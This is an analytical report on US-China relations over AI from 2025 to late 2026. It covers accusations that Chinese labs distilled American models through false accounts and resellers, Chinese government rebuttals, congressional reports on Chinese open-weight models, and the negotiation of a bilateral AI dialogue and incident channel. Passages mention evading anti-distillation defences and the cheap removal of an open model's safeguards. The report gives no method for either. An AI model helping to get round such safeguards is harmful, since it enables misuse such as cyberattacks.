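CSET, an American research centre, notes in its translation of the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry could consistently deny the accusation and defend the practice, but the defence does not support the denial. It relied more on the defence as the year went on, and in September it described distillation as a neutral technique that narrows development gaps and benefits poorer countries.

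MOFCOM's argument about release dates is weak. A company that releases a model weeks after an American one has had little time to build a copy from scratch, but it can still train on another model's answers late in the process. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

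The claim that some Chinese models lead in certain areas is better evidence of original work. Fudan University's essay adds that distillation cannot transfer a model's architecture, and cites DeepSeek's more efficient methods of handling long texts as Chinese innovations. This is sound, because a teacher model's answers don't show how to build an efficient model. But a company can invent a better architecture and still train its model on Claude's answers.

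Some of the best evidence that distillation mattered came from two people familiar with the Chinese company Z.AI, who told Reuters in November that its next flagship model was behind schedule. One said that increasingly effective American safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.AI had been relying on the outputs of American models. However, the sources were anonymous, and a delay at one company does not prove that distillation was the core of six companies' strategies.

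Global Times complained that the September advisory gave no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is fairer as a criticism of the advisory's totals, which outsiders cannot check, than of the accusations as a whole. Two American companies and three agencies described similar conduct, and Anthropic explained how it had traced the accounts, so large-scale unauthorised collection very probably took place. It is not known how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it.

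### Whether it was theft

The legal question is more open. According to Fudan's essay, there is no clear precedent on whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property. A customer who breaks a company's terms of service may owe damages for breach of contract, but the terms alone don't make every answer the company's property. American courts have also held that copyright requires a human author, which makes it hard to claim copyright in a model's unedited answers.

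In September MOFCOM accused some American companies of abusing their market position through 霸王条款 (*bàwáng tiáokuǎn*, literally "overlord clauses"), an everyday Chinese expression for one-sided contract terms. Its example was broad geographic restrictions, such as Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese companies. The ministry argued that the American government was using its security agencies to defend private commercial interests, and suspected it of trying to lend authority to those terms.

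This argument has some merit, because Anthropic says it excludes Chinese customers on national security grounds, so its terms are part of a policy of withholding technology as well as a way of protecting sales. But even unfair terms would not justify deception. If Anthropic's description is right, the companies hid who they were, used resellers and replaced accounts as fast as Anthropic closed them, which could be fraud regardless of who owns the answers. MOFCOM's two statements do not mention the false accounts, and Fudan's essay repeats the allegation without answering it.

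The charge of double standards has better support in some respects. Fudan's essay notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the Alpaca and Vicuna models using outputs from OpenAI's models, and that hardly anyone called this theft. However, those were small academic projects.

The essay also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere. In March 2026, developers discovered that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Anysphere had not initially disclosed. Anysphere could fairly be accused of hiding its use of Moonshot's model, but not of distillation, because it had started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use.

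Published weights also weaken MOFCOM's claim that American companies do the same thing. American companies do distil Chinese models. Nvidia's 2025 paper on its Llama-Nemotron models, for example, describes training them on answers from DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows this, whereas Anthropic forbids it for Claude. The ministry replied that China's openness is the more generous policy, which is an argument for American companies to change their terms but does not make the two cases alike.

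Fudan's essay is more convincing on how American companies obtained their own training data. Several authors sued Anthropic for downloading about seven million pirated books, and in September 2025 the company agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement. A court had earlier found that training on lawfully acquired books could count as fair use, which needs no permission. A company that relies on that principle will find it awkward to argue that learning from its model's answers is theft in itself. Elon Musk made the same point in February when he mockingly asked how the Chinese dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers.

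Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times in September that Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security. Bessent had just lent support to that criticism by saying of the AI race, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," in remarks reported on the day of the advisory. Such remarks make it harder for others to believe that the administration is only enforcing a contract. But the conduct Anthropic described would be deceptive even if governments were not competing over AI.

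### American moves against Chinese open models

The dispute spread to American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In a September 1 Global Times article, *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026), Gao and Huang accused American politicians, executives and researchers of spreading fear about these models. Wang Shouyang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two members of his team told the newspaper that the United States was in a period of "strategic ambivalence" towards Chinese AI.

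Two House committee chairmen showed some of that ambivalence in a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, acknowledging that Chinese models could offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. The House Select Committee on China published the letter in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), under the subtitle "A Recipe for Risk".

The chairmen released their full report on November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They argued that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models, and that cheap Chinese models would create a dependence as costly to undo as the one on Huawei's telephone equipment had been. They wanted the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support an American alternative, according to *US companies' use of Chinese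 open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner contains evidence against China's portrayal of itself as open. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would make it much harder for MOFCOM to contrast Chinese sharing with American monopoly.

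The report's safety argument is more serious than its commercial one. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the report, users can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. That danger exists whether or not Zhipu distilled anything. The July and September MOFCOM statements present open models as a benefit to everyone and do not address the danger.

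No Chinese ministry appears to have answered the House report by early December, perhaps because a public quarrel with two congressmen would have distracted from the Shenzhen meeting. The report also had no legal force, and MOFCOM had already made its case for open models in July.

### Whether sanctions followed

The United States appears not to have imposed any sanctions specifically for distillation by the end of November 2026. In April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The chairmen's November report still recommended that the government "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Zhipu had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named organisations, since January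 2025, before this dispute began.

Washington only shared information with the laboratories and advised them on defences, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The November chip rule on rented computing power hurt some of the same Chinese companies, but it was not a penalty for distillation. MOFCOM therefore never had to show what its promised countermeasures would be.

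## Signals of interest in talks, January 2025 to August 2026

While they argued over chips and distillation, the Chinese and American governments had no regular channel for discussing the dangers of AI. Their officials had held talks on the subject once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, under President Joe Biden. Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two sides had planned a second round of AI talks, but it did not begin after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

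The two delegations had come to Geneva for different conversations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese team, which objected to American controls on AI chips. Beijing seemed to regard the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese had sent mostly diplomats and generalists and had not engaged seriously with the risks of the most advanced models, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

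### Official statements before the Beijing summit

China's public signals in 2025 were few and general. On July 24, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about America's AI Action Plan. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025) records a formulaic two-sentence answer. Guo said all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" and should not emphasise "confrontation and competition". He neither offered talks nor set conditions for them.

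Beijing was willing to discuss AI with other Western governments. Two months earlier, it had hosted British officials for a day of talks, described in *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired the meeting, and four other Chinese agencies took part, including the internet regulator. Britain was an easier partner because it was not responsible for the chip controls that China resented most.

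The clearest signal of 2025 came from Xi when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. According to the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw "good potential" for joint work on AI and said the responsible departments should "strengthen dialogue and exchanges". The offer came from the person with the most authority to make it and had no conditions, but it was vague. Xi listed AI with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and did not say whether the two countries should discuss AI's dangers or uses.

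The same readout does not show Trump accepting the idea. His reported remarks do not mention AI, and the two presidents' agreement to cooperate covers "economic, trade, energy and other fields". The Chinese scholar Sun (2026) later wrote in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that both sides had said they would continue cooperating on AI, and took this as a sign that Washington saw the need for engagement whichever party was in power. However, the Chinese text of the readout attributes the idea of cooperating on AI only to Xi.

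The next signals came shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On April 24, a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the summit's agenda. That was one day after the White House memo on distillation and the same day Guo called the memo's claims groundless. Asked on May 7 who would lead any AI talks for China, the foreign ministry said it had no information. Fudan's scholars thought this reply implied that diplomats were treating AI as a key item, but the reply is weak evidence, because spokespeople give the same answer about many subjects.

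In an interview before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", without setting any condition, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion.

### What the two sides said at the summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, but the main documents that each side published at the time did not mention it. The Chinese readout of May 14, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), lists health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement among the areas for more cooperation, but omits AI, which Xi had named in Busan. Wang Yi's long account of the results the next day, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and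 Common Understandings* (2026), does not mention AI either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers beef, poultry and Boeing aircraft, but not AI.

On May 15, 2026, a Japanese broadcaster asked Guo what the leaders had achieved on AI. He gave no details and repeated the first sentence of his July 2025 reply, word for word in the ministry's English. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026), also records a question about whether the leaders had discussed semiconductor controls. Guo answered that China had often made clear its "principled position" on American chip exports, but he did not connect the subject to AI.

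American officials said more in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal hackers. He later ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, so it is odd that the fact sheet did not mention them.

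Beijing confirmed the agreement on May 19. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), Guo says that the two leaders had "constructive exchanges on AI" and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue". The question came from the state broadcaster CCTV, so the ministry probably planned to announce the agreement that day. Guo gave no date or subject for the dialogue and attached no condition. Officials may have needed the four days to agree on wording, or Beijing may not have wanted AI to distract from the "constructive strategic stability" that Xi presented as the summit's main result. Either way, the episode is a reason not to infer too much from what a readout leaves out.

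### From the summit to August

On June 5, CCTV asked Mao Ning about the AI race and calls for more China-US cooperation. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026) reports that she said AI should not belong to the major countries, and that it should certainly not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026), a *China Daily* article, reports that she said AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation". The second version is closer to Guo's 2025 wording.

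Mao then gave another formulaic reply, describing China's global initiatives and inviting everyone to the Shanghai conference in July. She didn't mention the dialogue that the leaders had agreed on three weeks earlier, although she could easily have done so in answering the question. She called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, which sounds like a complaint about export controls, but she didn't make it a condition for talks.

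*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the conference chair's statement in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. China hosted the conference, and the subject was close to the one Bessent wanted to discuss. But China's commerce ministry made its charge of "AI hegemonism" later that month, and no date for the dialogue followed. Bessent had predicted talks within four to eight weeks of the summit. They opened only in September, as part of wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

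Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had explained the American action plan, put some of the blame on Beijing, pointing out in early September that China had not publicly stated an agenda or specific objectives, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also called details of the dialogue "scant" in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, and recalled that earlier talks had turned into airings of grievances.

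### What scholars and former officials proposed

Chinese scholars had been much more specific than the ministries. Several knew their American counterparts from "Track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings where experts can try out ideas without committing their governments. Xiao's centre at Tsinghua had held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026. CISS (2026) reports that they worked on a shared vocabulary for "loss of control" and discussed misuse by non-state actors and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security.

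The work on vocabulary had a practical purpose, because the two sides often meant different things by "AI safety". Geopolitechs, whose writer has attended some Track II meetings, reported that Chinese policymakers and company staff often took the term to cover chip restrictions, model registration and content rules, while the Americans mostly meant catastrophes that future systems might cause. Some Chinese participants asked why a country with no federal AI law should lead the discussion.

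Early in Trump's second term, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying argued for cooperation on AI safety in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She also accused Washington of "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" by blocking Chinese technology. Fu treated American restrictions as an obstacle but did not say Washington must lift them before officials could meet.

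Others wanted the governments to talk again. In a June 2025 article in China-US Focus, Sheng Zhonghua, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, proposed a "strategic stability dialogue" on AI. Sheng called it "transactional", which may have been a sensible way to interest Trump. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called directly for reviving the official dialogue.

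On April 30, 2026, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, spoke at a meeting convened by Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill. Xue said it was inaccurate to describe a US-China "AI race", because the real contest was among companies worldwide to build good models with little risk to society. In the transcript, published as I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue suggests joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes Xue as calling such subjects "safe zones" within a real geopolitical rivalry. Xue named three obstacles: uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than the technology, and the rivalry itself.

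Xiao worried particularly about accidents. If an AI system fails and causes damage abroad, the other government may think it is under attack and retaliate before anyone has found the fault. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she therefore recommended better communication about major incidents, along with exchanges on testing and on military AI. By September she had added that the two governments could start by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and later turn these into a fuller crisis channel. They could also agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither would accept.

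Sun Chenghao, her colleague, started from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Sun wanted Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and thought China and the United States might extend it to other strategic weapons. A complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems seemed unrealistic to Sun. Experts could instead go through deployment and decision-making step by step, find where AI creates dangers, and look for limits both sides would accept. Because states keep nuclear matters secret and verification is difficult, Sun advised against rushing into detailed military talks and saw more room in civilian subjects such as biosecurity, deepfakes and unemployment.

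Cai Cuihong of Fudan was more guarded. She supported exchanges on safety incidents and ways of testing models, but only if they were reciprocal, and said China would not be "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models and scientific exchange.

Some Chinese experts also feared that joint testing could help American intelligence. A thorough inspection of a model might require access to its weights, code or training data. Many would refuse such access, but commitments are hard to trust without inspection. These experts also doubted that Congress or the next president would honour a deal. They worried, too, that a two-country arrangement would look like a "G2" and undermine China's claim to speak for developing countries. This may help explain why Mao responded to CCTV's question about Washington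 by talking about Shanghai.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wanted safety agreements to place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire was not speaking for Trump, but his remark is unlikely to have reassured any Chinese official who already thought safety talks were a way to slow China down.

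### Why agreement took sixteen months

Sixteen months passed between Trump's inauguration and the agreement in Beijing. One explanation is that Washington wasn't interested in talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they were more laissez-faire and "didn't seem particularly interested in it", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report. Sullivan had reason to defend his own administration's project, but Geopolitechs independently describes Trump's government as lukewarm, and his account fits the White House's rejection of global AI governance in early 2026.

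The timing also supports this explanation. The American attitude changed after Anthropic revealed Mythos, which could find weaknesses in software and quickly write attacks that exploited them. The Treasury official put AI on the summit's agenda on April 24, and three weeks later the presidents had agreed to a dialogue. The negotiation would probably have taken longer if China had been the main obstacle. But Mythos may have changed minds in Beijing too. The newspaper describes alarm in both capitals, and the think tank CICIR cited the model in a May essay on managing AI risks. Xi's offer in Busan shows that China was open to some kind of conversation in 2025, but it doesn't show that China was ready for technical talks about dangerous models.

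The other explanation is that Beijing tied talks to relief from export controls. The best evidence for this comes from Geneva, where, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese delegates were "motivated to lift export controls". Carnegie says that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" bargain in 2024 and should do so again. In 2026, trade negotiators on both sides were handling AI, and Fudan's scholars expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls.

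China clearly used talks to seek relief in 2024, but none of its official statements from July 2025 to June 2026 made relief a condition for talking. Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025 and approved the H200 that December. If Beijing had been holding out for chips, one might have expected either step to lead to a dialogue, but neither did. In May 2026, China agreed to talks although the two governments announced no new concession on chips. It went ahead with them in September, after Washington had tightened the rules on overseas subsidiaries and threatened sanctions over distillation. Chinese officials may have set conditions in private, but if so, they dropped them or settled for very little.

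Xiao's advice in September was also modest. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", but did not ask Washington to remove existing ones.

American indifference therefore better explains most of the delay between January 2025 and April 2026. It cannot explain the whole gap since the Geneva meeting, because the last eight months of Biden's term passed without a second one. It also does not explain the four months after the Beijing summit, when Washington said it wanted talks. By then the distillation dispute had damaged relations, and China still had not said publicly what it wanted to discuss.

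## The Washington agreement and the Shenzhen meeting, September to November 2026

The Trump administration held its first official talks with China about AI in New York in September 2026, as part of a negotiation about tariffs. In July, Reuters had reported, citing five people who knew of the plans, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side (Quartz, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington was interested in talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after the Shanghai conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). The dates don't support this, since Trump and Xi had agreed to open the dialogue in May, two months before the conference.

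### AI inside the trade talks

Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs economic relations with the United States, had come for the talks. Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that, a day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea.

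On September 24, Ministry of Commerce spokesman He Yadong said that China and the United States had held "their first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" presumably meant the first in that series of consultations, since officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. The spokesman described the trade agenda in some detail, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but mentioned AI in only one sentence, without giving topics or names.

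Chinese diplomats had used the AI talks in Geneva to object to chip controls. In New York, AI came up in a trade negotiation, but the two sides left out chips, even though they would have been a natural subject there. This is further evidence that Beijing was not making relief from the controls a condition for talking. Leaving chips out also matches what Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander had recommended for Brookings in July. They proposed a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, with delegations that paired senior officials with technical experts.

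### What Xi and Trump said on September 24

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. The dangers of AI were drawing unusual attention there that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns.

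On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. Hours before meeting Xi, he posted that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote. "That is China's position also." He added that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the post alongside China's readout of the talks.

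Xi, by contrast, said at the arrival ceremony that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good and to keep it "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. It also called the two leaders' remarks their first joint response to warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

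The closed talks lasted about 90 minutes. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, Xi said that the two sides can continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control. AI has its own paragraph in the readout. In Busan a year earlier, Xi had mentioned it in a list with telecom fraud and infectious diseases, and the readout of the Beijing summit in May did not mention AI.

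Xi's two safety points were "misuse", which is about people such as the terrorists and criminal hackers who worried Bessent, and "human control", which is about how the systems themselves behave. He proposed no test, limit or rule for either. Neither leader suggested anything that would slow a laboratory, so Trump's claim about China's position was not absurd, but they differed in what they were willing to say about the danger.

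Xi also told Trump that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". This was probably a complaint about export controls, though a much gentler one than the commerce ministry usually makes.

According to the Chinese readout, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so the only official record of those words at that point was Chinese. Trump may well have said something like this, since he could favour talking to China while opposing AI rules, but Chinese officials chose which of his remarks to print.

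Xinhua's long account of the meeting, which Global Times carried as *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), includes Trump's agreeable words but omits his post. Another Xinhua report, reprinted as *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), also focuses on common ground. Foreign newspapers showed Xi asking for safeguards and Trump resisting them, while Chinese state media showed the two presidents agreeing. During a state visit, Beijing presumably preferred to show an American president who endorsed Xi's view rather than one who needed correcting.

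The ministry's English translation also makes a slightly weaker case for cooperation than Xinhua's. In the ministry's version, the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more", while in Xinhua's they have "even more reasons to cooperate".

### Two texts of one agreement

Late on Friday, September 25, the White House published the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI.

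| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
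| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

The sentences are so alike that the two governments almost certainly worked from a common draft. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments count the September session as part of the new dialogue.

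The difference over the date is small. The American "by November" would allow an earlier meeting, while the Chinese "in November" commits both sides to the month when China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Korea Times thought the American wording also pointed to Shenzhen. The difference may only reflect loose drafting in Washington, though the Chinese wording would make it easier to notice if the meeting did not take place in November.

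AI was the seventh of eight items on China's list, after trade and drug enforcement and ahead of the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo. It was listed separately from the trade consultations, where the first session of the AI dialogue had taken place. The list doesn't show whether trade officials would keep running the dialogue or hand it to diplomats.

### Did Xi agree to call AI "super intelligence"?

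Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all US documents will use the new term. What China published gives little support to his government's claim that Xi had also agreed to the term. The Chinese list came out after the fact sheet and used "AI" throughout. The foreign ministry's readout used "AI" even when reporting Trump's remarks, and the ministry's spokesman was still using "AI" on September 28.

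However, none of these texts contradicts the White House. Xi may have politely raised no objection when Trump explained the name, and American officials may have recorded that as agreement. Or the two leaders may have agreed only on what Washington would call the talks in English. Either way, Chinese officials did not adopt the name in their own publications.

They had a practical reason not to. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump uses it for all AI. Someone who took "SI incidents" in the usual sense could conclude that it didn't cover a chatbot helping to attack a power station, a case that "AI incidents" includes.

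### The foreign ministry's answer on September 28

China insists on the UN as the main channel for AI rules, so a bilateral agreement with Washington called for an explanation. At the foreign ministry's briefing on September 28, a reporter suggested that the new dialogue was closer to the model the United States preferred. They asked whether China's stance on global AI governance had shifted, and whether the dialogue was an adequate framework for it.

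Guo Jiakun, the spokesman, answered neither question directly. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), he says China "consistently maintains" that the UN should be the main channel. He adds that China is willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue, which he calls an important way to promote AI for good and an "inherent element" of building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability".

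"Consistently" implies that nothing has changed, and "main channel" implies that the bilateral talks are not enough. Guo avoided answering either question with a flat "no". That answer might have sounded dismissive of an agreement that Xi had made four days earlier.

In his answer, he classified the dialogue as part of the relationship with Washington, which kept it largely separate from making rules for everyone else. This partly answered the Chinese experts who had worried about the appearance of a "G2". The separation was incomplete, since he also said that the dialogue would promote AI for good globally.

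Washington also said that the talks would not produce global rules. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Beijing, by contrast, wants global rules but thinks they should come from the UN. The shared limit probably made the agreement easier to reach, but it also restricts what the dialogue can achieve.

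State media edited the exchange differently. Global Times included the suggestion that China's stance had shifted and put China's responsible attitude in its headline. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) left that suggestion out, reduced the question to whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework, and began with China's willingness to talk.

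### "A constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability"

In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means a balance in which neither nuclear power would gain by striking first. Sheng Zhonghua applied the term to AI in 2025. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi gave it a much wider meaning, presenting it as a new vision for the whole relationship. In Washington he said this meant that cooperation would be the mainstay, competition would stay within proper limits, the two sides would manage their differences, and they could expect peace.

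The United States accepted the phrase in May, but with a condition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the relationship was to rest on "fairness and reciprocity", words that Trump often uses about trade. By September, both governments' texts included "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". "Respect" sounds like a Chinese addition, since He Yadong had just described the trade talks as following "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation". In this standard Chinese diplomatic formula, "respect" generally covers China's political system and its claim to Taiwan.

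The phrase is useful to Beijing mainly as an alternative to America's description of the relationship as a race, which one side wins by leaving the other behind. Chinese officials can now say that a particular measure exceeds the "proper limits" on competition, a standard that an American president has endorsed. When Washington restricted rented computing power in November, Chinese ministries complained that it had gone against the leaders' common understandings. Nobody has defined the proper limits, so Beijing can apply the standard to almost any measure it dislikes.

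It also makes the AI talks harder to abandon. If the dialogue is an "inherent element" of Xi's vision, as Guo said, an American who cancels it or a Chinese official who suspends it in protest over chips would also damage that vision.

American officials have been less careful with the wording. On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted a "constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report. That sentence omitted "respect" and "strategic stability" and replaced "fairness" with "balance". Such changes would suggest a new policy if a Chinese minister made them, but Bessent may simply not have thought the exact words mattered.

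The phrase is also poor evidence that Beijing trusted Washington. Two weeks before the visit, Hass (2026) argued in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* that Trump had made notable conciliatory gestures while his administration pressed ahead with competitive measures, and that Beijing remained wary.

### Shenzhen

In the same speech, Bessent set out a fuller agenda for the AI talks than either government had published in September. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", even though the Trump administration does not require such testing at home. He also expected them to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He said neither country should have any illusions about their differences.

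Washington issued its new chip rule on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi differed mostly over global rules. Trump had rejected such rules at the UN in September and still agreed to the bilateral dialogue two days later, so his words in Shenzhen did not imply that he was abandoning the dialogue. Xi looked like the more cautious of the two without offering a binding limit on Chinese developers. He repeated the principle of human control that he had stated in Washington, which sounded like a bigger commitment than it was next to Trump's warning.

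China had a better platform for this in Shenzhen than in Washington. Xi was the host, and the audience included leaders from across Asia and the Pacific, some of whom had been weighing Chinese and American offers on AI. But Trump and Xi had a crowded agenda. According to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), they also joined Vladimir Putin for the first three-way summit of the United States, China and Russia, and were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

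### The November round and the incident channel

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI, but neither had said what would count as one. A conversation between the presidents might satisfy the wording of the promise, though specialists would need their own meeting to discuss testing models and handling incidents.

On November 17 that round was still "due", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AI came up at the summit in Shenzhen two days later, but that does not establish that officials held the promised exchange. Bessent, who was to lead the American side in September, planned to travel to China for the summit. The September texts named no leader for either side.

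In its headline on Bessent's speech, Sputnik's Chinese-language service announced that the United States and China were starting a "new round" (新一轮) of AI dialogue, but in the article Bessent says only that the administration has begun work on one.

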